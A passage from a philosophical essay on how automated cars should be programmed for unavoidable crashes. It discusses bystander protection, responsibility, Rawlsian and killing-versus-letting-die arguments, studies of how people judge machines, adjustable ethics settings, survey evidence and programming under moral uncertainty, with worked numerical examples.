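| Man on the pavement in the truck case | Yes, so uninvolved | Yes, so uninvolved |
| Motorcyclist in the next lane | Yes, so uninvolved | No, so involved |
| Café customer in the path of a skidding car | No, so involved | Yes, so uninvolved |

Without choosing between the accounts, Hübner and White propose that cars minimise harm among the people involved but give special protection to the uninvolved. Other road users would find such a car easier to predict than one that always calculated the best overall outcome. Hübner and White also observe that the pictures in studies such as the Moral Machine generally show people on the road or stepping onto it, so the answers provide little evidence about bystanders.

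The proposal is attractive, but it needs a clearer boundary. Most people can't get to work or school without walking beside a road, so it would be odd to say they consent to the danger by being there, and almost as odd to say so of cyclists. Gogoll and Müller could also accept part of the proposal on grounds of self-interest. People who know that cars will never mount the pavement can let their children walk there without worrying, and they might accept slightly worse odds in a crash in return.

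### Who created the danger

Responsibility for the danger is another reason to treat people differently. According to Nyholm, Kamm noted in a 2020 paper that the people in a trolley case are equally innocent, whereas in a real crash some may be more morally liable to be harmed than others. Antti Kauppinen makes almost the same point. If a reckless road user causes an emergency, it seems fitting for that person to bear more of the risk than someone who took every precaution.

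Woollard reports in *The New Trolley Problem* that Kauppinen goes further. If an ordinary car is heading for an innocent bystander, Kauppinen thinks that a third party who can redirect it must do so, even if this kills the driver, because the driver is responsible for the risky situation. He considers users of driverless cars similarly responsible, and infers that the cars should shift risk from outsiders to users. Woollard agrees that responsibility matters but suspects that this account is too simple, because it may also matter that the driver would count as killing the bystander.

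In the truck case, the truck driver bears most of the responsibility if he fell asleep, and none if he had a heart attack. The passengers have only taken a ride, and one of them may be a baby. Their responsibility seems too slight to determine who should die, though it may be enough to break a tie between one passenger and one pedestrian.

Liability weakens the advance argument because it depends on what people do, and six people with equal chances have not done anything yet. But engineers can write a rule that depends on who created the danger, as Geisslinger and colleagues did when they included a term for responsibility in their planner. Such a rule would probably be in everyone's interest, since exposing careful people to less risk than reckless ones would encourage care. It would be hard to apply, though, because a car can detect a truck on the wrong side of the road much more easily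 than it can determine why the truck is there.

### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

Derek Leben's algorithm also starts from people who don't know which position they will occupy, but it leads to a different rule. John Rawls thought that people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a veil of ignorance would be cautious and want the worst position to be as good as possible. Leben applies this idea to collisions, so his algorithm picks the manoeuvre whose lowest individual survival chance is highest.

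The table applies it to the earlier truck figures and to another invented crash.

| Option | Lowest survival chance | Everyone else's chance | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck case: brake | 0.60, each of five passengers | 1.00, the pedestrian | 2.0 |
| Truck case: swerve | 0.10, the pedestrian | 1.00, five passengers | 0.9 |
| Other crash: go left | 0.10, one person | 0.99, five people | 0.95 |
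| Other crash: go right | 0.11, the same person | 0.12, five people | 5.29 |

In the truck case the algorithm brakes, because 0.60 is higher than 0.10. Many people who object to killing the pedestrian will welcome this result. In the other crash it steers right, which gives one person an extra 1% chance of living and almost certainly kills several others. Keeling objects that Leben's rule gives too much weight to the claims of the worst-off person, and this second crash strongly supports the objection.

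Also, people behind a veil probably wouldn't choose this rule for crashes. Rawls defended such caution partly by arguing that people behind his veil couldn't estimate their chances of ending up in each position. Here they can, because five people are in the car and one is on the pavement. Someone equally likely to be any of the six is more than twice as likely to die if the car brakes, so she would need an unusual attitude to risk to prefer braking.

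It also matters when someone applies the rule. With the truck figures, each rider in the invented town has a lifetime risk of about 2.2 in 10,000 if the cars always brake. If the cars always swerve, everyone's risk is 0.9 in 10,000. Correctly applied, the same principle would therefore lead a designer to choose swerving, to protect whoever faced the greatest lifetime risk, but would lead a car using Leben's rule during the crash to brake.

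### Planning a response and judging one

Nyholm and Smids suggest that different principles may apply to planning for accidents and to judging a driver afterwards. Their suggestion is easy to accept if the judgement is about blame, because a driver's fear may excuse her but doesn't help an engineer choose a rule.

It is harder to accept if the judgement is about what should have happened to the man on the pavement. A company could then be right to adopt a plan for its cars to swerve, even though every swerve would be wrong. Kowalczyk's lever raises the same problem, because someone is right to start pushing it and then has to stop. A company can't stop partway in the same sense, because its plan consists of the swerves its cars will make. If it believes they will all be wrong, it shouldn't adopt the plan.

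The principles can differ in a more modest way. A company may be justified in adopting a rule and still owe something to the people it harms, much as Kamm thinks turning the trolley infringes the one person's right even when it is permissible. In the invented town, the riders gain far more safety than the other residents lose, so the town could charge riders a small fee for each journey. Some of the money could go to the families of pedestrians killed by a swerve, but the dead can't receive compensation, so it would be better to spend most of it on barriers between the pavement and the road.

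## Whether killing and letting die apply to a program

If the car in the truck case swerves, it kills the man on the pavement. If it stays in its lane, the truck kills the five passengers, and the car at most fails to save them. Most people think killing is harder to justify than letting die, which counts against swerving even though it saves more lives. But people usually apply this distinction to someone who pushes, steers or stands by during an emergency, whereas a programmer writes the code or approves the trained network months before anyone is in danger.

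### Foot's duties and Kamm's principle

Philippa Foot explained the distinction between killing and letting die by arguing that negative duties, which are duties not to harm people, are stronger than positive duties, which are duties to help them. Keeling illustrates this with two of her cases. The driver of a trolley whose brakes have failed will kill five workmen on one track or one workman on another. He has a negative duty to all six, so he may steer towards the one. A surgeon could kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Her negative duty not to kill the one is stronger than her positive duty to save the five, so she must let the five die.

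The bystander in the switch case isn't driving anything, so if she leaves the switch alone she only lets the five die. By Foot's reasoning she should leave it alone, yet most people think she may turn the trolley. (Thomson herself later decided that she may not.)

Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm would explain why the bystander may act and the surgeon may not. It permits a rescue that itself harms a smaller number of people, as when turning the trolley away from the five kills one, but it doesn't permit harming the smaller number as a means to the rescue or as a side effect of something that merely leads to it.

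Foot and Kamm seem to disagree about the truck case. By Foot's reasoning, the car should stay in its lane, because swerving kills one person and staying only lets five die. By Kamm's principle, swerving may be permissible, like turning the trolley. An engineer told to "respect the difference between killing and letting die" would therefore have to ask whose version to use. Agreeing that a bystander should divert the trolley doesn't settle the matter either. Lawlor (2021), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, starts from that assumption and still concludes that a car shouldn't swerve if that imposes risks on others.

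### The skidding motorcyclist

Keeling describes a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding across the road towards a crowd on the pavement. If an automated car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If the car accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid, and the pedestrians will be unharmed. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, because requiring it to kill the rider would be too demanding. If so, avoiding harm can't be the only thing that matters in a crash.

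Foot's duties count against ramming the rider, and Kamm's principle probably does too, since the impact kills him and the rescue is only a further effect of the impact. The main doubt is that the rider, though innocent, is part of the danger. Keeling also doesn't say whether the rider would survive hitting the crowd. If he wouldn't, ramming him would shorten his life by only a moment, and the argument for braking would be much weaker.

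Braking is an action too, since a planner sends new commands many times a second and has no option of doing nothing. If the car counts as letting the pedestrians die, that is because the danger comes from the motorcycle, not because the software was idle.

Engineers can put this difference into an objective function. Keeling notes that a car's utility function may treat an outcome in which it kills a pedestrian differently from one in which it allows the pedestrian to die. Suppose, with invented numbers, that braking gives each of four pedestrians a 0.75 risk of death, that ramming is certain to kill the rider, and that a death the car causes counts $k$ times as much as one it fails to prevent. Then

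$$C_{\text{brake}} = 4 \times 0.75 = 3, \qquad C_{\text{ram}} = k$$

and the car brakes if $k$ is above 3. With twelve pedestrians at the same risk, it would brake only if $k$ were above 9. This makes killing very costly without ruling it out, which many believers in the distinction would accept, since they think a large enough number of lives can justify a killing. The harder job is to specify which deaths the car causes. Software can easily count the people the car hits. But if the car stops abruptly and a van behind it veers into a cyclist, the car may have caused a death without touching anyone.

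A developer could instead state the distinction in prose and train a model on it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent". One of its articles gives causing harm more weight than allowing it, and adds categories such as enabling and redirecting. A developer who trained a driving model on that article would still have to test whether the model treated ramming the rider as redirecting a skid or as killing a man.

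### Driver, bystander or author of a rule

So far, the car has been the one killing or letting die. The programmer's part is less clear. Suppose an automated car is itself the danger because its brakes have failed, with five pedestrians ahead of it and one to the side.

| The programmer resembles | Car brakes and the motorcyclist hits the crowd | Car without brakes goes straight on into the five |
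|---|---|---|
| A driver at one remove | Lets the crowd die | Kills five |
| A bystander at a switch | Lets the crowd die | Lets five die |
| The author of a general rule | Has told cars not to kill one person to save others | Has told cars not to turn towards a smaller group |

If programming a car counts as driving it indirectly, Foot's conclusions about the trolley driver also apply to the programmer, and it is permissible to program a car without brakes to turn towards one person rather than several. This view fits the way people hold a company responsible when its car hits someone. But a driver knows which car she is in and can see the people in front of it, while the programmer has set a response for thousands of cars and may never learn that one of them used it.

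The comparison with a bystander is less convincing. A bystander comes across a danger that other people created, whereas a manufacturer built the car and put it on the road, so it can't easily claim that the car just happened to be heading for five people. The comparison fits a remote operator who takes over another company's car in the last few seconds better.

A programmer is most accurately described as someone who writes a general rule, and the distinction between killing and letting die still applies to what the rule requires. Writing "brake" is as much an act as writing "ram", so a programmer can't claim to have merely stood by. But a medical council that forbids surgeons to kill patients for their organs also acts when it writes that rule, and some patients die who would have lived under a different one, yet nobody thinks the council killed them. The distinction depends on what the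 council tells surgeons to do. Likewise, a programmer who writes "brake" has told the car to let the crowd die, while one who writes "ram" has told it to kill the rider.

### Whether a machine can be bound not to kill

Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves deny that the distinction applies to the car. They describe a continuum from people's intentional acts to natural disasters such as earthquakes, and they place autonomous machines near the earthquakes. According to Woollard, they argue that machines can't act for reasons because they lack attitudes such as beliefs and desires, much as Purves and colleagues argued about weapons. They think these attitudes require consciousness, which machines lack at least for now, and conclude that machines aren't agents.

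If that is right, a car that rams the motorcyclist violates no duty, just as an earthquake doesn't. Its behaviour can be better or worse only in its results, so the best machines would be those that always produced the best results. A designer would have a reason to make the car ram the motorcyclist whenever that saved more people.

The Philosophers' Magazine's *Robot Ethics 2.0* summarises Talbot and colleagues' argument that the ethics of robots should be consequentialist, but that this doesn't make it permissible for people, who are moral agents, to create such robots. Talbot and colleagues find it hard to see how designing and deploying a machine that will kill someone could be less wrong than killing her oneself, because the programmer's intentional act is clearly connected to her death. But they argue that certain kinds of uncertainty could make it permissible to build a consequentialist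 robot even if consequentialism is false.

The constraint on killing thus applies to the designer rather than the machine, and a delay of some months does not seem to weaken it. A householder who rigs a shotgun to fire at whoever opens the door kills the person who opens it, even if he has been abroad for months. A landlord who never installs a smoke alarm lets his tenants die in a fire. Both are absent when the death occurs, but the distinction between killing and letting die still applies. A crash rule differs from the shotgun because it may reduce everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be hurt, which might justify the killing but would not turn it into letting die.

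The designer's responsibility also makes the dispute about consciousness less important. The philosopher Christian List argues that artificial systems can have beliefs and desires in the way companies do, and that engineers could feasibly build morally responsible ones. The pedestrian has some protection whether List is right, and the constraint can apply to the car directly, or Talbot and colleagues are right, and it applies to the people who made the car.

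The difficult case is a trained network that rams motorcyclists even though nobody intended it to. Talbot and colleagues focus on deliberate programming, and Woollard thinks it is unclear what they would say about a failure to prevent such behaviour.

### Doing harm through a car

Woollard's account starts with two cases about Bob, who has a poisonous snakebite and must reach hospital quickly. In one, a boulder blocks the road, and Bob can clear it only by pushing it down a slope onto Victor, who is trapped there. In the other, the boulder is already rolling towards Victor, and Bob could stop it with his car but would then reach the hospital too late. Most people think Bob must not push the boulder in the first case but may drive on in the second.

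Woollard explains this by tracing how Bob's behaviour leads to Victor's death. When Bob pushes, an unbroken series of events connects the push to the death. When he drives on, only the fact that his own car wasn't in the way connects him to the death. Both judgements rest on what it takes for a body or a possession to belong to someone. Other people may not interfere with it as they like, so Bob may not push, and they may not demand its use whenever they need it more, so he may drive on.

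A driver can do harm by letting a vehicle continue on its course. Warren Quinn imagined a rescuer on a train that is taking him to save five people, with a man trapped on the track ahead. If the rescuer deliberately lets the train continue for the sake of the five, Quinn thought, he harms the man through the train, because he controls it and intends what it does. Woollard doubts that control and intention explain this. Someone who could easily stop a log from rolling onto his enemy, but doesn't because he wants him hurt, only allows the harm. A driver too frightened to steer out of a skid does harm to the pedestrian she hits, although she intended nothing. Woollard thinks the difference is that people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body.

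Nobody has quite that relationship to a driverless car. Woollard therefore thinks society may have to settle by convention whether to count the car's actions as the owner's or the maker's, or to treat the car as if it were itself an agent. Once such a convention exists, the constraint against doing harm applies. Woollard rules out a convention with no constraint, because it would let a car taking a patient to hospital run over someone trapped in the road. So the convention would mostly settle who counts as having killed the pedestrian, and society would have much less choice about whether the car may kill him.

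The permission to let people die changes more when the choice is programmed. Keeling says it would be too demanding to make the car ram the motorcyclist, and Woollard asks for whom. If the car is empty, nobody inside gives anything up. The programmers have to write some response anyway, and writing "intervene" need not demand more of them than writing "brake". It could be too demanding if they risked prosecution for an unjust killing, or if the response made the car behave badly elsewhere. Otherwise, Woollard thinks, regulators could reasonably require empty cars to minimise traffic deaths. Woollard sets aside whether killing the rider is permissible.

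The point is clearer in a case where nobody has to die. Suppose the rider has fallen clear and only his motorcycle is sliding towards the crowd. A human driver could refuse to block it with her car if the impact might kill her. An empty car would suffer only some damage to its bodywork, so its manufacturer would struggle to defend having programmed it to keep out of the way.

A driver who puts her car in the motorcycle's path risks her own life, but when an automated car does this with a family on board, the software moves them into danger while they do nothing. Woollard compares them to a person inside a heavy metal sphere that someone pushes off a footbridge to stop a trolley. The passengers' protection against being sacrificed therefore replaces the driver's permission not to sacrifice herself. A designer who accepts this should program the car to block the motorcycle when the car is empty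 and perhaps to keep clear when it is carrying passengers.

### How people judge machines that kill

In 2015 Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues published two online experiments, with 316 participants in total, that used a new version of the trolley dilemma to test whether people judge robots by the same standards as humans. According to the summary in Hristova and Grinberg's *Should Moral Decisions be Different for Human and Artificial Cognitive Agents?* (2016), participants thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save several. They blamed the human more for acting than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot equally for both. In an earlier experiment, where the victim's death was the means of saving the others, participants judged acting to be worse than doing nothing for both robot and human.

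Hristova and Grinberg ran a similar experiment. A runaway trolley in a metal plant is heading for five workers, and whoever controls the plant's trolleys can stop it by dropping a sixth worker onto the rails, or by dropping a container with that worker on top. The controller is a man called Cyril, a humanoid robot that thinks and feels like a person, or an automated system. Each of the 328 participants read one version, in which the controller either acts or doesn't.

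| | Human | Humanoid robot | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought the controller should act | 70% | 74% | 75% |
| Permissibility of acting, from 1 to 7 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Permissibility of not acting, from 1 to 7 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Blame for either choice, from 1 to 7 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The differences in the first row were not statistically significant. The way the worker died mattered far more, with 83% favouring acting when he fell with the container and 62% when his body had to stop the trolley. The gap of 0.8 between human and robot in the second row is a little under half a standard deviation. Participants rated acting as more right than not acting by about 0.7 standard deviations for the robot and about 0.9 for the automated system, but the difference for the human was not significant.

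These results are weaker than they look. The ratings of acting come from *Should Robots Kill?*, a 2015 report by Hristova and Grinberg on 159 participants, so the two papers aren't independent replications. In the 2015 analysis, the difference in permissibility between the human and the robot was barely significant (p = 0.046), and the difference between the human and the automated system was not significant (p = 0.077). Both machines were also introduced with a description set in 2050, while Cyril was given only a name, so the science-fiction setting may explain some of the gap.

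Later work found different patterns. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, ran three experiments with 626 people. In the trolley dilemma, participants judged artificial agents to be more immoral and more blameworthy than humans, whichever option the agent took. In the footbridge dilemma, they judged humans and artificial agents similarly and condemned the push. Zhang and colleagues call their explanations of this pattern speculative. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80% of participants thought the agent in a missile-strike dilemma should launch, whether it was a human drone pilot or one of two artificial agents, but the blame they assigned differed by agent.

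The 2015 participants had also expected the sacrifice more from a robot than from a human. Later work casts doubt on that difference. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Malle and Scheutz (2021) conclude that people apply the same norms to humans and machines when asked how an agent should decide. Differences in blame seem more persistent, though whether the human or the machine is blamed more varies. Newer work has not settled the question. In December 2025, Wiedemann, Marchesi and Wykowska published *When I Choose for You*, which reports choices that 20 people made on behalf of another person, as a baseline for later experiments with robots.

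Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares trolley cases to scientific experiments because people's judgements about them help to test and revise moral principles. But a judgement can test a principle about programming only if the person is judging the programming. The automated system in Hristova and Grinberg's study "independently makes its own decisions" during the emergency, so their results don't show what people think of a response that somebody fixed beforehand. To find out, researchers could keep the machine and the deaths the same, vary only whether an engineer set the machine's response a year earlier or an operator chose it on the spot, and ask participants to judge that person.

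Hristova and Grinberg suggest that participants were more willing to let the machines kill because they saw them as lesser moral agents. In a separate test, 32 students rated the human 5.9 out of 7 for responsibility for his actions and the robot 3.6, even though the robot was described as human in everything but material. If people are more willing to let a robot kill for that reason, the reason doesn't extend to the engineers who program it.

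## Whose moral judgement the program should carry out

If a thousand drivers each met the truck, some would brake and others would swerve, without anyone having to decide whose values were right. A company that puts the same software in a thousand cars has to make that decision. It can program the cars to do what it thinks its customers would want, what its own staff think best or what a regulator demands, or it can let each customer choose.

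### The moral proxy problem

An artificial agent that can't bear moral responsibility acts on behalf of people who can, and Thoma calls it their moral proxy. The moral proxy problem is that it is often unclear who these people are. Thoma distinguishes between low-level and high-level agents. Low-level agents are those who would have faced the individual choice without the machine, such as a car's owner or a local authority that now uses software for health decisions. High-level agents are those who can control the choices of many machines, such as designers, distributors and regulators.

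The vocabulary of moral proxies predates Thoma's chapter. Anders Sandberg and Heather Bradshaw-Martin wrote about "moral proxyhood" in 2013, and Jason Millar's article *Technology as Moral Proxy* appeared in 2015. Millar argued that the car should stand in for its user.

Even among low-level agents, there may be more than one candidate for whose judgement the program should carry out. A nursebot replaces a nurse but serves a patient. If the patient refuses his tablets, a proxy for the patient would accept the refusal, while a proxy for the nurse might offer them again later. A driverless taxi could act for the driver it replaces, the passenger, who may never use it again, or the company that owns it.

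Thoma distinguishes two reasons for asking whose moral judgement a machine should carry out, which are to know who is responsible for harm and to know whose perspective designers should take. If a team tried to program what a car's owner would want on reflection, without giving her any control over the result, it would be deciding from her perspective, but she could hardly be blamed. Thoma points out that many writers adopt the owner's perspective without arguing for it when they move directly from a verdict about one dilemma to a rule for cars, or collect such verdicts from the public, as the Moral Machine did. The choice of perspective also affects how a machine should treat risk, because a regulator considers many journeys together.

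Thoma bases one argument for the low-level answer on responsibility. If users are the only people who could be held responsible for what a machine does, it would be unfair to blame them for a choice they didn't control, especially one that made sense only from a regulator's point of view. But it is doubtful that only users could be held responsible, and Britain's 2024 act shows that a legislature can place much of the responsibility on a company.

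### The ethical knob

Millar wants designers to leave the choice to the user where they reasonably can, by giving the car an adjustable ethics setting that determines whom it protects when harm is unavoidable. Nyholm (2018) reports in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars* that Sandberg and Bradshaw-Martin see a further advantage in such settings, since people who have chosen one are easier to hold responsible for its results.

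The most detailed version comes from Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*. In its simplest form, the knob has an altruistic, an impartial and an egoistic position. Because real crashes involve probabilities, they also describe a continuous version, in which the passenger's life has a weight of $x$ and another person's life a weight of $1 - x$. If the car can either swerve and endanger its passenger or hold its course and endanger a pedestrian, it compares

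$$x \times P(\text{passenger dies} \mid \text{swerve}) \quad \text{with} \quad (1 - x) \times P(\text{pedestrian dies} \mid \text{hold course})$$

and takes the option with the lower figure. Suppose these probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. At the impartial setting of 0.5, swerving scores 0.25 and holding course 0.35, so the car swerves. If the passenger turns the knob to 0.6, the scores are 0.30 and 0.28, and the car drives on towards the pedestrian. At 0.95 it would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this last setting. They think each legal system should limit how selfish the knob can be, and that a manufacturer who allowed illegal settings should share the liability.

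They also hope the knob would restore a defence that programmers lack. A driver who saves her own life at someone else's expense may be able to plead necessity, and they suggest that a passenger who set the knob may be able to as well, because the crash threatens her life. This seems doubtful, because by their own account the defence requires a present danger, and there is none when she sets the knob in her driveway.

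The main argument for adjustable settings is about political fairness. Reasonable people disagree about how cars should crash, and many liberals think governments and large companies shouldn't impose one side's answer in such a disagreement. They can instead leave the decision to individuals, much as a state with several religions leaves worship to its citizens.

But a knob also builds in someone else's moral judgements. Contissa and colleagues' knob lets a passenger set how much weight the car gives her life relative to other people's, and it has no setting for someone who thinks a car should never turn towards a bystander. When the passenger is in no danger, the knob has no effect and the car minimises deaths. Somebody had to choose that rule for everyone, along with the range of settings and presumably a default that many owners would never change.

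Supporters of adjustable settings often say that a compulsory setting would be paternalistic. Thoma replies that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately theirs to make, so the complaint assumes the car should be the user's proxy. A ban on egoistic settings is more like a speed limit near a school than a seat-belt law, because it mainly protects other people. The complaint would be stronger against a rule that stopped an adult travelling alone from setting her car to sacrifice her for a pedestrian.

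Patrick Lin called adjustable settings a "terrible idea", because some owners might choose on racist grounds. Nyholm suggests a compromise, in which all cars must stay within certain limits but people may choose to be more altruistic than others expect. This would rule out racist settings while still letting owners choose to sacrifice themselves. It would still need a rule for passengers, since a parent who chooses a more altruistic setting also chooses it for her children in the car.

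*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that cars should have no ethics settings, whether personal or compulsory. A company can leave out any ranking of victims, but as with any refusal to codify a moral decision, its designers will still have determined how the car responds to the truck.

### Why selfish settings can hurt everyone

Gogoll and Müller argue that people would be better off without the choice of how their own car is programmed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ana and Ben each ride and walk equally often, and that each is sometimes the pedestrian in front of the other's car. A selfish car never endangers its passenger but adds 6 in 10,000 to the other person's lifetime risk of death. A harm-minimising car removes that added risk but adds 2 in 10,000 to its own passenger's risk. The table gives each person's total added risk per 10,000.

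| | Ben's car minimises harm | Ben's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's car minimises harm | Ana 2, Ben 2 | Ana 8, Ben 0 |
| Ana's car is selfish | Ana 0, Ben 8 | Ana 6, Ben 6 |

Whatever Ben does, Ana lowers her own risk by 2 if she chooses the selfish setting, and the same is true of Ben. If both follow their own interest, each has a risk of 6, but if both chose the harm-minimising setting, each would have a risk of 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In real traffic, Ben stands for everyone else on the road, and Ana can't bargain with all of them. A law requiring the harm-minimising setting would lower Ana's and Ben's risks to 2 each.

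Pan (2022), in *Autonomous cars*, summarises Gogoll and Müller's example of three people in two cars. Selfish settings lead to 1.5 deaths on average, which is the average if the occupants of either car are equally likely to die. The compulsory setting always saves the car with two people, so one person dies. For someone with an equal chance of being any of the three, the compulsory setting lowers the risk of dying from a half to a third.

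The argument assumes that people are at risk both as passengers and as pedestrians. In a crash like Ana and Ben's, a man who rides everywhere and never walks is not endangered by other people's cars being set to protect their own passengers. For him the compulsory setting adds a risk of 2 and removes none, so it isn't in his interest, although requiring it may still be fair.

The argument also treats every departure from harm minimisation as selfish. If Ana sets her car never to turn towards a bystander, because she thinks killing is worse than letting die, she may be accepting more danger for herself. Ben then has no grounds in the payoff table for calling her selfish. Gogoll and Müller therefore have a good case against selfish settings, but their case for one particular compulsory setting depends on using self-interest to settle a moral disagreement.

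Thoma uses their argument to show that the low-level and high-level answers may lead to the same software. Users who understand the table have their own reasons to want a common rule, just as they have reasons to want coordinated driving that prevents traffic jams. The rule can also be neutral between their moral views, provided that each view supports it.

### What people want for their own cars

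The survey evidence for this conflict comes mainly from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016), which reports six online surveys of Americans run in 2015. The earlier figures come from these surveys, in which most people approved of cars that save the most lives but would rather buy ones that protect them. The first survey used a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median participant put the most moral programming at 85 and the programming they expected at 70. Approval of sacrificing the passenger depended on how many pedestrians it would save. In the second survey, only 23% on average approved when it would save just one.

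The fourth survey shows most clearly that people wanted different algorithms in their own cars than in other people's. Its 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms according to how moral each one was, then did the same for how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and again for how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. An algorithm that would kill the car's passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

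A government could end the dilemma by making the harm-minimising algorithm compulsory, but participants disliked that too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 out of 100 without such regulation and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation might lead to more deaths by delaying safer cars. The arithmetic is plausible. If driverless cars would prevent 10,000 deaths a year and the compulsory setting another 100, a four-day delay would cause more deaths than the setting prevents in a year. But we can't tell from answers about an imaginary purchase how long the delay would be, and the researchers warn that attitudes may change.

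The dislike of regulation is a puzzle for Gogoll and Müller. Ana and Ben would both vote for the compulsory setting because it lowers their risk from 6 to 2, but most survey participants didn't react that way. One likely reason is that researchers asked them to imagine being sacrificed as passengers, but not being the pedestrian whom the same rule would save.

Later experiments support that explanation. When researchers asked people to judge a crash as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, the answers depended strongly on the perspective. People tended to protect themselves even when more people would die as a result, though their preference for saving the larger number grew as more lives were at stake. Krügel and Uhl found less selfishness in a representative German survey about ordinary traffic, in which people chose between levels of risk rather than between deaths. Participants were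 willing to accept some risk to themselves to benefit other road users. The conflict in the American surveys may therefore come partly from scenarios in which the passenger is certain to die.

Nyholm doubts that such surveys can serve as premises in an ethical argument, partly because nobody asked the participants to justify their answers. It makes sense to hope that other people's cars will drive altruistically while one's own does not, but that would be much harder to defend as a principle. The Mercedes manager who said that the company's cars would put their occupants first withdrew the statement after a public outcry. Nyholm suspects that the people who objected weren't thinking of themselves as future Mercedes owners.

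### Whether agreement makes a rule right

Himmelreich thinks that philosophers who look for the correct answer to a trolley case are asking the wrong question. A trolley case is about one person's decision, but a society has to choose rules for its roads while its members disagree about morality. It therefore needs "a kind of compromise" that society can broadly accept. Himmelreich says the same of everyday matters such as crosswalks.

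Keeling agrees that a solution needs broad acceptance but denies that acceptance is enough to make it right. If the rule were whatever a procedure derived from people's preferences, nobody could object that the preferences were immoral. But if 90% of a country wanted cars to steer towards members of an unpopular minority, the immorality of that preference would be a reason to reject the result, even if officials had counted the votes correctly. Keeling adds that moral argument and public acceptance often go together. For example, the case for laws against theft and murder rests partly on moral claims, and hardly anyone objects to that.

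Keeling is right about the minority, but a narrower version of Himmelreich's point still holds. Even if a regulator's ethicists knew the correct weight to give a pedestrian's life, this wouldn't entitle them to impose it, whereas an elected legislature might be entitled to impose a weight that was somewhat wrong. A company that wants to program its cars responsibly therefore needs to know both whether a rule is right and who may decide on it.

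Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that counting preferences also requires moral decisions. Somebody must decide who has a say, how to record their views and how to combine them.

| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Minimise deaths | Protect bystanders | Protect passengers |
| 35 | Protect passengers | Protect bystanders | Minimise deaths |
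| 25 | Protect bystanders | Minimise deaths | Protect passengers |

If only first choices count, minimising deaths wins with 40 votes. But protecting bystanders would win a direct vote against either alternative, because 60 people prefer it to minimising deaths and 65 prefer it to protecting passengers. The same opinions can therefore lead to differently programmed cars, depending on the counting method, and they can't determine which method is fairer.

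Baum and Slavkovik also discuss a condition that the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, that some decisions should belong to individuals whatever the majority wants. Their example is a phone that blocks nude images because its owner objects to them. The case for letting owners choose a car's ethics setting is much weaker, because that choice affects pedestrians, while the phone owner's choice mostly affects what she sees.

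### Programming under moral uncertainty

Designers may also be unsure themselves which moral theory is true. In 2017 Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim proposed that they handle this doubt much as they handle doubt about facts. A planner that can't tell whether a pedestrian will step into the road weighs each possibility by its probability. Designers could likewise weigh each moral theory by their credence in it, meaning how confident they are that it is true. If $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$ and $c_i(a)$ is how bad option $a$ is according to that theory, the car should choose the option with the lowest

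$$C(a) = \sum_i p_i\,c_i(a)$$

Suppose a team has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that requires minimising deaths and 0.4 in one that forbids turning towards a bystander. In the invented truck case, braking causes an average of 2.0 deaths and swerving causes 0.9. Under the second theory, braking is not wrong and swerving has some badness $v$.

| | Brake | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths (credence 0.6) | 2.0 | 0.9 |
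| Never turn towards a bystander (credence 0.4) | 0 | $v$ |
| Weighted total | 1.2 | 0.54 + 0.4$v$ |

The totals are equal when $v$ is 1.65. If turning towards the bystander is as bad as three deaths, the car brakes, even though the team thinks it should probably swerve. This is an attractive feature of the method, since a cautious person might avoid an act with a 40% chance of being gravely wrong.

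Neither theory supplies $v$, since the first counts deaths and the second prohibits an act but need not specify how many deaths a violation is equivalent to. Sepielli (2018) counts the difficulty of comparing values across theories among the most serious worries about this approach. If the prohibition is absolute, $v$ is infinite, so a credence of 1% in it would be enough to make the car brake for any number of passengers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* treats such domination by unlikely but extreme moral considerations as a general problem.

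One response is to put the theories on a common scale by assuming the difference between the options matters equally under each. Here that makes $v$ equal to 1.1, and the car swerves. But then the calculation only follows whichever theory has the higher credence, and it can't account for the decision being far more serious under one theory than under the other.

Another response is to treat the decision as a vote among the theories, with votes in proportion to credence. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, Bogosian (2017) applied this idea to machines, building on William MacAskill's work. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) favour the weighted sum where theories are comparable and other methods where they aren't. One is the Borda count, which needs only rankings because it gives an option a point for every option that a theory ranks below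 it.

In the truck case, the Borda count gives swerving 0.6 points and braking 0.4. Now suppose the planner adds a second way of braking that is slightly worse according to both theories. Swerving beats two options on the first theory and none on the second, so it scores 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The original braking option scores 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.4, so the car now brakes because of an added option that nobody would choose. This is a serious defect in a planner that compares hundreds of nearly identical trajectories. Engineers would have to group the trajectories before any vote, and how they grouped them could decide the result.

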